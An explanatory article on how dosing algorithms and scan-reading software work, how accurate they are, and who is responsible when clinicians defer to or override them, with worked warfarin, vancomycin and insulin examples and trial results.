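# Algorithmic dosing and scan reading in healthcare, and who answers for the decision

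## What do these systems do, and who makes the decision?

Algorithmic dosing uses software to work out how much of a drug a patient should get. Computer-aided scan reading uses software to look for signs of disease on X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Some of this software is a fixed formula that a person could follow on paper, some is a statistical model, and some is machine learning, where developers fit a program to many past examples instead of writing out its rules. Here, "system" refers to any of these. A clinician usually still approves the system's output before it affects the patient's care, but it is hard to say what that approval means when the system is right most of the time.

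### A dose and a scan

On a hospital ward, for example, a patient with type 2 diabetes often needs two kinds of insulin injection: a long-acting (basal) one once a day and a rapid-acting (bolus) one before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). Most hospitals in Austria still record readings and doses on a handwritten chart. The Austrian guidance *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)* (2026) lists the usual problems with these charts: illegible entries, copying mistakes, and staff who raise the dose too slowly because they fear hypoglycaemia.

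GlucoTab, from the Austrian company decide Clinical Software, replaces the chart. Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, tested it with 30 patients on a diabetes ward in Graz. For each new patient, the software calculates a starting daily insulin total from age, kidney function and body weight, and splits it evenly between basal and bolus. It then calculates each new daily total from the last 24 hours of glucose readings, and a physician confirms the total once a day. The software proposes a dose to the nurse after each finger-prick reading, in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at bedtime.

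So it is already a bit messy to say who decided tonight's dose. An algorithm proposed it, a physician approved the day's total some hours earlier, and a nurse accepted the figure and gave the injection. Any of the staff could override the system, meaning reject its output or change it. They rarely did. Physicians kept to 94.2% of the suggestions, and nurses accepted 99.5% of the basal doses and about 85% of the bolus doses. The typical correction took 2 units off a bolus. (The study had no comparison group, the ward specialised in diabetes, and two of the authors work for the company, so this is weak evidence of how an ordinary ward would behave.)

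The scan case looks simpler. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. In November 2025 it cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a program from the Canadian firm mlHealth 360 that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull. According to the summary in FDA (2025), the program only sends a "suspected bleed" finding to the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. It does not outline the bleed, name its type, or take any scan off the list. It has no screen of its own, so the user chooses whether and how to display the finding. The radiologist must still view the full images, whether or not the program flags the scan.

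### Levels of authority

Both products leave the last step to a person, but some others do not. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US insurers use to pay for medical services, keeps a scale of how much the software does and how much remains for the physician. It revised the scale, *CPT Appendix S*, in May 2026. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) had summarized the scale's upper end in three verbs, "interprets", "recommends" and "acts". These billing categories do not map perfectly onto responsibility, which depends on what has to happen between the software's output and the patient. There are roughly four possibilities.

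Some systems, such as Scaida and Annalise Enterprise, only supply information. Annalise Enterprise, which the regulator cleared in March 2026, flags suspected strokes. According to the labelling in FDA (2026), the absence of an alert does not rule out a stroke, and the program will never lower a scan's place in the queue. However, moving one patient's scan forward makes another patient wait longer.

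A system may instead recommend a specific action that a clinician has to approve. GlucoTab and iNCDSS, both insulin systems, work this way. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested iNCDSS in three Chinese hospitals, where it calculated doses for the next 24 hours and physicians reviewed and confirmed them on their morning rounds. The AMA's wording seems to put such software at Level I of "autonomous", but "decision support" is the better name for any system whose output a clinician must accept before it affects the patient.

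More autonomous systems act unless someone stops them. The MiniMed 630G, an insulin pump that patients wear at home, sounds an alarm when glucose runs low. It suspends insulin delivery when the wearer cannot respond, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*. A newer pump algorithm, described in the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter*, can also act on a predicted low. It pauses insulin for between 30 minutes and two hours, and the wearer can restart it at any time. The patient is the person who can override the pump, but may be asleep when it acts.

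In the most autonomous systems, called closed loops, the system measures the patient and delivers the dose itself. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the MiniMed 780G describes a pump that clinicians or patients can program to adjust insulin automatically, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. A doctor still prescribes the pump, but nobody approves each dose, so the AMA asks physicians to supervise this kind of software over many interventions, checking whether the treatment is meeting its goals.

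### How common they are

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, counts 1,614 entries in the 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology. The previous December, the list had a little over 1,300 entries, of which Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 as imaging products. Dosing is a much smaller field. The Austrian guidance names GlucoTab as the only ward system of its type with European certification and Glucommander as its authorised counterpart in the United States.

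Figures on how much these systems are used are less certain than figures on which ones may be sold. AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. However, Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes the 81% as "awareness or use", and TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports 72% from what it presents as the same survey. Most of this use is paperwork and reading. The most common use, according to AMA's *physician ai sentiment report*, is summarising medical research, which nearly four in ten physicians do with AI. Help with diagnosis, the listed use closest to scan reading, is less common.

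### What the accuracy figures mean

Makers of scan-reading systems usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. In its test, Scaida reached a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7%.

A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient has the disease. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have it, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people scanned (its prevalence):

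positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 10,000 people are screened and 60 of them (6 in every 1,000) have the disease. A system with 80% sensitivity flags 48 of the 60 and misses 12. If its specificity is 98.5%, it also flags 1.5% of the 9,940 healthy people, or about 149. Of the roughly 197 people flagged, 48 have the disease, or about 24%. The system is quite accurate by the usual measures, but about three in four of its flags are false because healthy people far outnumber people with the disease.

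The share of Scaida's flags that are true also depends on how common bleeds are. The company tested the program on 294 scans, of which 63.9% showed a bleed. At that rate, about 93% of flags would be true. Bleeds are much less common in emergency departments. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* covered 682 trauma patients, of whom 14.4% had a bleed (38.4% of those with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma). If Scaida's sensitivity and specificity held up there (they might not, since small bleeds are harder to find), about 56% of its flags would be true across the whole group, and about 45% among the minor cases. A radiologist who dismisses half the flags in that setting may be right to do so.

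Values will differ for other products and hospitals. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports a prospective study by Savage and colleagues, which tested a bleed detector from the Israeli company Aidoc on 9,954 head scans at a single centre. In that study, 79.2% of the detector's flags were correct.

None of these measures applies neatly to dosing, where a dose can be too high or too low by any amount and a patient can often tolerate a small error. When assigning responsibility, a dose counts as "wrong" if it is far enough off to do harm.

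### Four ways it can go

A clinician defers to the system when they act on its output after forming no judgement of their own, being unsure, or reaching a different conclusion. Clinicians can defer to or override a system that is either right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | The clinician defers | The clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | The decision harms nobody. The record holds an output and an approval that agree. | The patient suffers from the clinician's error. The record holds the right answer beside the clinician's rejection of it. |
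| The system is wrong | The patient suffers from the system's error. The record holds an output and an approval that agree. | The patient escapes the error. The record holds a disagreement, and no injury that would make anyone look into it. |

The two kinds of deference in this grid look the same in a record of decisions. Ying and colleagues recorded whether physicians followed each recommended dose and found that they adopted 752 of 760. That count doesn't distinguish the doses physicians checked and agreed with from those they accepted without checking, or show whether the eight refusals helped. People sometimes accept a system's output against the evidence, a habit called automation bias, but a logged approval is poor evidence for or against it.

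Clinicians face the greatest legal risk when they override a system that was right. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag and the patient deteriorates, the patient's lawyer can show a court the time-stamped warning in a claim for negligence, meaning care below the standard of a reasonably competent clinician. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false flag gets no comparable credit, because no harm follows.

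A scan-reading system can raise a false flag or miss a bleed. Deferring to a false flag sends a healthy person for unnecessary tests or treatment. Deferring to the system when it misses a bleed leaves a sick person untreated, and the record contains no flag to alert whoever reviews the case. A radiologist might also appear to have overridden a flag they never saw, because the user decides how to display Scaida's findings. If the log contained a flag and the report described a normal scan, a reviewer couldn't tell from those records whether the radiologist had rejected the warning or not known about it.

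Scans make it easier in one respect to settle blame afterwards, because the image stays on file and another radiologist can read it again. With a dose, nobody can find out what the rejected amount would have done to the patient.

### Who controls what

Three parties influence each of these outcomes. The manufacturer picks the training data, sets how strong a suspicion must be before the system flags it, and decides when to change the software. Harrison-AI, the maker of Annalise Enterprise, trained it on more than 200,000 brain scans that radiologists had labelled. The manufacturer also writes the instructions for use, including everyone else's duties. For comparison, the FDA document quotes the labelling for an older product, Rapid NCCT Stroke. That labelling makes clinicians "ultimately responsible for reviewing full images per the standard of care".

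The hospital or clinic decides whether to buy the system, where the flags appear, who confirms the doses, how much training staff get and how many scans a radiologist has to read in an hour. Clinicians often have less say in these decisions than they would like. In the AMA survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be involved in, or at least consulted on, decisions to adopt AI.

The clinician controls the individual case. A doctor or nurse can accept the system's output, override it, look at the whole image or take another glucose reading before injecting anything. With decision support, clinicians have real power over the patient's treatment but little control over the quality of the advice or the time available to check it. In a closed loop, the doctor exercises much of that power earlier, when prescribing the device, and some of it passes to the patient who wears it.

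People can mean several things when they call one of these parties "responsible". Someone is causally responsible for a harm if their action or inaction helped cause it. Someone is morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, which normally requires that they could have known better and acted differently. Someone is legally responsible if the law makes them answer for it, usually by paying compensation.

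Causation, blame and legal liability can easily fall on different people. Suppose a flaw in the algorithm makes the bedtime insulin dose too high, but the figure looks ordinary and the nurse injects it. The nurse, the developers and the physician who confirmed the day's total all helped to cause the resulting hypoglycaemia, but few people would blame the nurse much. Whether the patient could recover money, and from whom, depends on local law and on what a competent nurse would have noticed.

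## How does an algorithm work out a dose?

If an insulin dose is too high, the fault could lie in the formula, in a number someone entered, or in the patient records developers used to build the system. Where to look depends on how the system works. Developers have built dosing systems using at least four methods: regression equations, Bayesian updating, feedback from a sensor or meter, and reinforcement learning.

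### Regression: warfarin

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how slowly the blood clots. On the first day they have no test result to go on, so an equation can help by predicting the dose the patient will eventually need.

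Two genes account for much of the difference in how much warfarin patients need. One, VKORC1, codes for the enzyme that warfarin blocks. The body needs this enzyme to reuse vitamin K and form clotting factors, and people with the "A" version of the gene need less of the drug. The other, CYP2C9, codes for a liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent half of the warfarin mixture. People with variant 2 or 3 break it down slowly.

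To build a regression equation, researchers collect patients whose stable dose they already know. They test which characteristics go along with a higher or lower dose, then fit a weight to each so that the equation comes as close as possible to the real doses. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, a review of these methods, adds a last step, in which the researchers compare predicted and actual doses in a separate group. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC) did this in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), with 4,043 patients to build the equation and 1,009 to test it. Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016) print it in full in the supplement to a guideline on genetic testing for warfarin:

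√(weekly dose in mg) = 5.6044 − 0.2614 × age in decades + 0.0087 × height in cm + 0.0128 × weight in kg + 1.1816 if the patient takes a drug that speeds up the liver enzymes − 0.5503 if the patient takes amiodarone (a heart-rhythm drug) − the amounts below

| Characteristic | Subtract |
|---|---|
| VKORC1: one A copy / two A copies / not tested | 0.8677 / 1.6974 / 0.4854 |
| CYP2C9: one copy of variant 2 / one copy of variant 3 | 0.5211 / 0.9357 |
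| CYP2C9: two copies of 2 / one of each / two copies of 3 | 1.0616 / 1.9206 / 2.3312 |
| CYP2C9: not tested | 0.2188 |
| Race: Asian / Black / mixed or not recorded | 0.1092 / 0.2760 / 0.1032 |

For a white 60-year-old who is 170 cm tall, weighs 75 kg, takes no interacting drugs and has none of the listed variants, the sum is 5.6044 − 1.5684 + 1.4790 + 0.9600 = 6.475. Squaring it gives about 42 mg a week, or 6 mg a day. If the same person had two A copies and one copy of variant 3, the sum would fall to 3.842 and the dose to about 2.1 mg a day. Without a genetic test, the equation gives 4.8 mg in both cases, which is somewhat low for the first patient and more than double what the second one needs.

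The genes therefore matter most for people who need unusually low or high doses. Among patients who turned out to need 21 mg a week or less, the IWPC's genetic equation predicted the dose to within 20% for 49.4%, compared with 33.3% for an equation without genes. Among those who needed 49 mg or more, the figures were 24.8% and 7.2%. Even so, the genetic equation was off by more than 20% for about half of the low-dose patients and three quarters of the high-dose ones. *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008), which produced a rival equation, found that genes and clinical facts together explained 53–54% of the variation in dose, compared with 17–22% for clinical facts alone.

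Regression typically fails on a patient who differs from the others in a way the equation has no term for. Johnson and colleagues list other CYP2C9 variants (5, 6, 8 and 11) that lower the dose a patient needs and are most common in people of African ancestry. If a laboratory looks only for variants 2 and 3, someone with variant 8 appears to have no variant, and the equation gives too high a dose. The race term doesn't fix this, because in the example above it would take about 8% off the dose of every Black patient, whether or not they carried one of these variants. That includes carriers of a variant in the gene CALU, who need about 14.5% more warfarin than others. Age can cause the same kind of problem. *Height, VKORC1 1173, and CYP2C9 Genotypes Determine Warfarin Dose for Pediatric Patients* applied the IWPC's adult equation to children in southwest China and found that it overestimated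 the dose in 44 of them.

### Bayesian updating: vancomycin

A regression equation makes one prediction and stops. Bayesian dosing starts from a similar prediction and then revises it with measurements from the patient.

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe staphylococcal infections, and too much of it can damage the kidneys. What matters is the patient's exposure over 24 hours, the area under the curve of blood concentration against time (AUC24). When the patient is receiving regular doses and the level has settled into a steady pattern:

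AUC24 = daily dose ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of vancomycin each hour, mostly through the kidneys. The usual target for total exposure to the drug over 24 hours (AUC24) is 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Kalliainen, Renko and colleagues (2026) note in *Vancomycin AUC24 Estimation for Children with Bayesian Forecasting and First-Order Equations* that this target comes from a 2020 US guideline.

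Suppose a patient's age, weight and kidney function suggest a clearance of 4 L/h. A daily dose of 2,000 mg should then give an exposure of 2,000 ÷ 4 = 500, in the middle of the range, and an average blood level of 500 ÷ 24, or about 21 mg/L. But the laboratory reports 35 mg/L. If we assume for simplicity that the sample caught the average level, this result, taken alone, implies a clearance of about 2.4 L/h.

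The result could be slightly off, though, and a clearance as low as 2.4 may be unusual for this kind of patient. So the software looks for a compromise. In its simplest form, it searches for the clearance that makes this sum as small as possible:

(clearance − typical clearance)² ÷ variance between patients + (measured level − predicted level)² ÷ variance of the measurement

If patients vary a lot and the laboratory is precise, the estimate is close to the measurement. If the estimate is 2.5 L/h, the exposure is 2,000 ÷ 2.5 = 800, well above the range, and the dose that would bring it back to 500 is 500 × 2.5 = 1,250 mg a day.

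Real software also has to estimate how widely the drug spreads through the body, and the sample can be taken at any point between doses. *A Free Open-Source Bayesian Vancomycin Dosing App for Adults* (Oommen, Thommandram and colleagues, 2022) describes how the VancoCalc app does this. The app chooses one of four published population models according to the patient's size and whether they are critically ill. It then tries many pairs of values for clearance and volume, calculates the blood level each pair would produce at the time of the sample, and compares that with the measured level. In a test on 52 patients, the app used each patient's first level to predict the second. The median error was about 3 mg/L, which is fairly good, but the error for one severely obese patient was 23 mg/L.

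Choosing the wrong population model is probably the most serious weakness, because the software still produces a precise-looking figure. The Japanese *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* counted roughly 90 published models. In *Impact of Sampling Strategy and Population Model on Bayesian Estimates*, Ekkelboom, Hobart and colleagues (2025) ran the same blood levels from 44 hospital stays by severely obese patients in Montana through two of them. The two estimates of exposure agreed within 20% in only 59.1% of cases, and the largest gap was 73.7%. Using one blood level instead of two made little difference, with estimates agreeing within 20% in 97.5% of cases. A hospital can therefore change its patients' doses just by changing the model in its software.

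The weight given to the measurement is also a choice. Kalliainen and colleagues ran one model on children's blood levels with two settings for measurement error. In seven cases the original setting, which allowed predictions to stray further from the laboratory result, gave exposures 19–46% higher than the tighter one. (Several of those children had levels too low for the laboratory to measure exactly, so neither estimate was very reliable.)

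A simple recording error can also badly distort the estimate. The drug's half-life in these children was around three to four hours, so a sample taken three hours earlier than recorded could show nearly double the expected level, and the software would then underestimate clearance. If the kidneys are failing, even a correct estimate can be out of date by the next dose.

### Formulas and feedback: insulin

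Patients with type 1 diabetes often calculate their mealtime insulin with a formula that would fit on an index card. *AIDCare*, a 2026 prototype for diabetes care, uses this version:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how far one unit lowers blood glucose. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* sets them at 15 g and 20 mg/dL for its virtual patient. Suppose this patient is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, has a blood glucose of 180 mg/dL and a target of 120 mg/dL, and injected 4 units two hours ago. If insulin works for four hours and wears off at a steady rate, 2 units are still active. The dose is 60 ÷ 15 + (180 − 120) ÷ 20 − 2 = 4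 + 3 − 2 = 5 units.

If the true glucose is still 180 but the meter shows 260, perhaps because of sugar on the patient's finger, the correction rises from 3 units to 7, and the dose from 5 units to 9. The 4 extra units lower glucose by a further 80 mg/dL, taking the patient towards a dangerously low 40 instead of 120. The correction factor cancels out of this calculation, so whatever its value, a reading that is 80 too high sends the patient 80 below the target unless something else limits the dose.

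Most calculators have limits. *AIDCare*, for example, caps the dose and lets only clinicians change the two ratios. But similar products can use different formulas. The calculator in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* subtracts active insulin only from the correction, while *AIDCare* subtracts it from the whole dose. If the patient above had 5 units still active, *AIDCare*'s formula would give 2 units and the pump's would give 4, assuming that the pump's correction can't go below zero. The ratios may also be wrong. The app in *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* calculates both from the patient's total daily insulin, so an error in that figure affects the dose for every meal.

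The formula treats each meal separately, while a feedback system also uses what happened after the last dose. At the University of California, San Francisco, a hospital algorithm calculates each new insulin dose from the earlier doses and the earlier and current glucose readings, according to Krigel's *Algorithm Improves Blood Sugar Control in Hospitalized Patients*. The physician enters only the starting dose. If glucose stays high, the algorithm raises the next dose without anyone needing to know why the first was too small.

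Insulin keeps working for hours, so a pump that doses every few minutes has to keep track of the insulin still working from earlier doses. If it dosed based only on current glucose, adding insulin whenever the level was high, it would give several more doses before the first had taken full effect. The closed-loop algorithm in *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* tracks this insulin by adding up, at each moment, the part of every earlier dose that is acting on the patient.

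Model-predictive control goes further and uses a model of the patient to predict glucose levels. Say the model predicts that glucose will reach 200 mg/dL in a few hours with no extra insulin, 160 with 2 more units and 120 with 4. The pump selects the 4-unit plan but delivers only the first small part of it. A few minutes later it takes a new reading and makes a new plan. If the patient has gone for a run in the meantime, the new plan will contain less insulin.

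This constant replanning corrects a brief sensor error fairly well, but not a sensor that always reads 80 too high. The pump would try to bring the displayed glucose to 120 while the real glucose fell towards 40. An automatic pause for low glucose might not help, because it depends on the same sensor. Developers can add a separate limit on the insulin itself. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, a 2026 study on virtual patients, combines such a limit with predictive control.

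### Reinforcement learning: sepsis

All the methods so far need someone to set a target, such as an INR or a glucose level. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has no equally clear target. Intensive care doctors treat it with fluids through a vein and drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors), but a short-term improvement in blood pressure doesn't guarantee that the patient will survive. In reinforcement learning, developers specify only the final outcome they want, and an algorithm searches past records for the sequence of treatments that seems most likely to lead to it.

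The best-known attempt at algorithmic dosing is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes its design. The developers sorted patients' vital signs and laboratory results into a set of states and assumed that the current state captures everything relevant about the patient's past. For each state, the system estimates the value of every possible treatment and recommends the treatment with the highest value.

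Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, built a similar model to show what can go wrong. Two of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski and Faisal, were among the authors. The model has these parts:

- **States.** The team took 47 measurements on 19,275 intensive-care patients, averaged them over four-hour periods and grouped similar ones together.
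- **Actions.** There are five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.
- **Reward.** The model receives 100 points if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and nothing before that.
- **Policy.** This is the finished set of recommendations, one action for each state.

The algorithm works backwards from the reward to the policy. The value of an action in the last period is the average reward of the patients who received it. The value of an earlier action is the average value of the states it led to, assuming the best available action from then on, discounted by 5% per period for the delay. The algorithm repeats this calculation over the records to fill in a table of values.

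Algorithms that learn from patient records can be misled because doctors don't choose treatments at random. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in the same state, doctors gave 80 a high dose of vasopressor, and half of those died. They gave the other 20 a low dose, and two died. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, the high dose has an average value of 0 and the low dose 80, so the algorithm will recommend the low dose. But the doctors may have chosen the low dose for patients who looked less ill in ways that the records don't capture. Severity of illness would then be a confounder, a third factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

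Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway, so minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried, looked better by comparison. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a similar criticism from 2019, that a rare action can score highly because its value is based on a few patients who happened to do well.

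A trial would reveal such errors, but it would be unethical to run one without some evidence that the policy is safe. Researchers therefore try to estimate from old records how patients would have done under the new policy, which they call off-policy evaluation. The standard approach, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

weight = the product, over all the patient's treatment periods, of (probability that the policy would choose the treatment given) ÷ (probability that doctors would choose it)

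If the policy recommends only one action in each state, a single mismatch with the doctor's action makes the product zero, and the patient drops out of the estimate. The average patient in these data stayed for 13 periods. Even if doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time, they would agree 13 times in a row for only about 1% of patients.

In the actual test, 25 of the 3,855 patients had been treated as the policy advised throughout, and these patients weren't typical, since they had stayed for fewer than four periods on average. Another version of the calculation ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, because the patients doctors had left untreated were healthier. Estimates based on a model of the patients avoided the matching problem but came out at about 70 points, when by the authors' reckoning 50 points would already mean that nobody died.

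As a simpler check, some researchers plot the death rate against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths are often lowest where the two agree. Gottesman and colleagues got this encouraging result for their policy, but they got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random. Their policy's recommendations were also unstable. When the team regrouped the same patients from a different random starting point, the new policy agreed with the old one on only 26% of treatments.

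The developers of the AI Clinician answered their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They called the work a proof of concept and said they had never meant to release a medical device. They had also restricted the system to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and doctors had chosen more than two thirds of its recommendations at least 5% of the time. This is a good answer to the charge that the system recommends bizarre treatments, but it helps much less with the evaluation problem. If doctors choose the recommended treatment only 5% of the time at each step, very few patients will have received the whole recommended sequence.

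These objections apply more to some uses of reinforcement learning than to others. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a system for managing glucose could earn a reward at every step that the patient's glucose stays in range, so researchers could judge individual doses instead of waiting for one outcome at the end.

### What a clinician can check

A nurse or doctor with a minute to spare can check much more of a warfarin dose than of a sepsis recommendation.

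| Method | What a clinician can check | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | The arithmetic, the patient's details, and any drug or variant that has no term in the equation | Whether unmeasured traits make this patient unusual |
| Bayesian updating | The recorded times of doses and samples, the population model in use, and whether kidney function is changing | Whether a different model would give a very different dose |
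| Insulin formula or pump | The carbohydrate count, the active insulin, and a second glucose reading if the first doesn't fit the symptoms | The prediction behind each small dose from a pump |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether the dose is within the range that doctors normally give | Whether the treatment caused the good outcomes in the records |

Some software also rates its own output, though these ratings can mislead. The vancomycin program that Ekkelboom and colleagues studied rates how well its predicted curve fits the measured blood levels. It rated 76.8% of fits "good" when it had two levels to match, and 97.6% when it had only the later, lower one. A curve can match one point more easily than two, so the program gave better ratings when it had less information.

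### Language models as dose calculators

Clinicians can also type a dosing question into a chatbot. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested six free tools between July and September 2025. They asked for antibiotic doses for three patients with failing kidneys and compared the answers with a consensus they had reached from the literature. On average, the tools' answers matched it 63% of the time. OpenEvidence, which its makers market as a medical tool, scored 94%, and Google's Gemini scored 28%.

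The inconsistency is arguably worse than the errors. When investigators asked the same tool the same question three times, the recommended daily dose varied by 0 to 1,000%. All the methods above should give practically the same dose each time if the settings and inputs are the same. The tools' explanations weren't a reliable guide either. In one answer, Claude set out sensible equations for a 10 kg child but then recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day, when the literature supported 800–1,200 mg. It also misstated its own dose per kilogram by a factor of ten.

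Companies have updated these tools since, so the scores may not describe current versions. This caution applies even more to *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, a 2025 study of GPT-4 and three other older models. Clinicians found life-threatening advice in 16.3% to 57.1% of the drug plans, depending on the model. Neither study measured how often clinicians ask chatbots for doses.

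In another design, described in *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation* (2026), a language model that can process images helps to estimate the carbohydrate in a photographed meal, but a fixed formula calculates the insulin dose. The formula always gives the same dose for the same estimate, and anyone can check it. If the estimate is wrong, though, the dose will be wrong too. For example, if a food is 20% carbohydrate and the system overestimates the portion by 150 g, it counts 30 g of carbohydrate that isn't there. At one unit of insulin per 15 g, the patient takes 2 units too many.

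## Are algorithmic doses as good as clinicians' doses?

In a few trials, algorithmic doses have controlled patients' glucose or blood clotting about as well as specialists' doses. In several others, they have worked better than the doses patients chose on their own. A system that adjusts insulin every week may easily do better than a patient who rarely adjusts it, without being any better than a good diabetes doctor. So the care the comparison group received matters as much as the size of the difference.

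Most insulin trials measure time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose stays within target limits, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

### Insulin: the system against specialists

The most demanding comparison so far is the trial of iNCDSS, the Chinese hospital system. Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes to two groups for five days. iNCDSS calculated the insulin doses for one group, and three senior physicians, each with more than ten years' experience in endocrinology, set them for the other. All the patients wore glucose sensors to measure the result, but they couldn't see the readings and the physicians didn't use them to decide treatment.

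Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% in the physicians' group. After adjustment, the difference was 2.7 points, or about 39 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to call the system non-inferior if they could rule out a loss of 6 points, and they did. They couldn't show that the system was better, because the interval includes zero. The 6-point margin was fairly generous, since it amounts to nearly an hour and a half a day.

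The trial compared physicians who had the algorithm with physicians who didn't. In the iNCDSS group, endocrinologists chose the type of insulin regimen before the five days began, and the algorithm only adjusted the doses within it. Physicians also had to approve each day's doses, and declined eight of the 760. Because they declined so few, the result probably reflects the algorithm's doses fairly closely, but nobody knows what would have happened without the review. One bad dose among those eight could have mattered more to a patient than a few percentage points of time in range.

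Nobody in either group had a glucose reading below 40 mg/dL, the usual sign of severe hypoglycaemia. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a group of 75 patients could have no such events even if the true rate were about 4%. The researchers also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or surgery during their stay, and the hospitals served standard meals. Surgical and general wards, which have many patients like those excluded and few endocrinologists, arguably need a dosing system most, but this trial provides little evidence of how well iNCDSS would work there.

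An earlier trial in type 1 diabetes had a similar result. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises the trial, in which Nimri and colleagues (2020) compared an AI system's insulin adjustments with physicians' adjustments at several centres. Time in range was 50.2% with the system and 51.6% with the physicians, which met the trial's test for non-inferiority. But both groups spent about half the day out of range, so matching a physician doesn't guarantee good control.

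The one claim that an algorithm outperformed professionals comes from Ying and colleagues, who cite a 2019 trial of d-Nav, an insulin system for people living at home. Professionals with the system achieved better glucose control than professionals alone. Both groups had professional help, so the trial showed that d-Nav added to that care but didn't test whether it could replace it. The system adjusts doses every one to four weeks. Few clinics could see every patient that often, so some of the benefit may come from more frequent adjustment rather than better choices of dose.

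### Insulin: the system against the patient alone

The differences are often larger when patients in the comparison group adjust their own insulin. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes a 16-week trial with 30 participants who had type 2 diabetes and took insulin once a day. For one group, an algorithm recommended a dose change each week based on the previous two weeks of glucose sensor readings. The other participants monitored their own blood sugar and adjusted their insulin to match. Average time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm, a gain of about five hours a day, and from 50.2% to 55.3% in the comparison group, a gain of a little over an hour.

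The algorithm may not explain the whole result. The participants who used it also had a continuous glucose sensor, and someone who can watch their glucose climb after a meal may eat differently the next day. The trial can't separate the effect of the sensor from that of the dose advice. It was also small, and Novo Nordisk, which makes the insulin the participants took, paid for it. The researchers say they need longer trials with more people.

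*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, a 2025 trial in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes, avoids the sensor problem because all participants had the same kind of glucose sensor for 12 weeks. Half received weekly recommendations for their long-acting and mealtime insulin, and half used a calculator whose settings did not adapt. HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects average glucose over roughly three months. It fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the recommendations and from 8.6% to 8.5% with the calculator.

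The estimated benefit was 0.40 points, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75, so the true effect could range from negligible to useful. Nobody reported severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids that can follow a lack of insulin. This trial gives better evidence than the Virginia trial that the dose advice itself helps, but it compared the system with a fixed formula, so it doesn't show how the system would do against a diabetes specialist who revised the settings every week.

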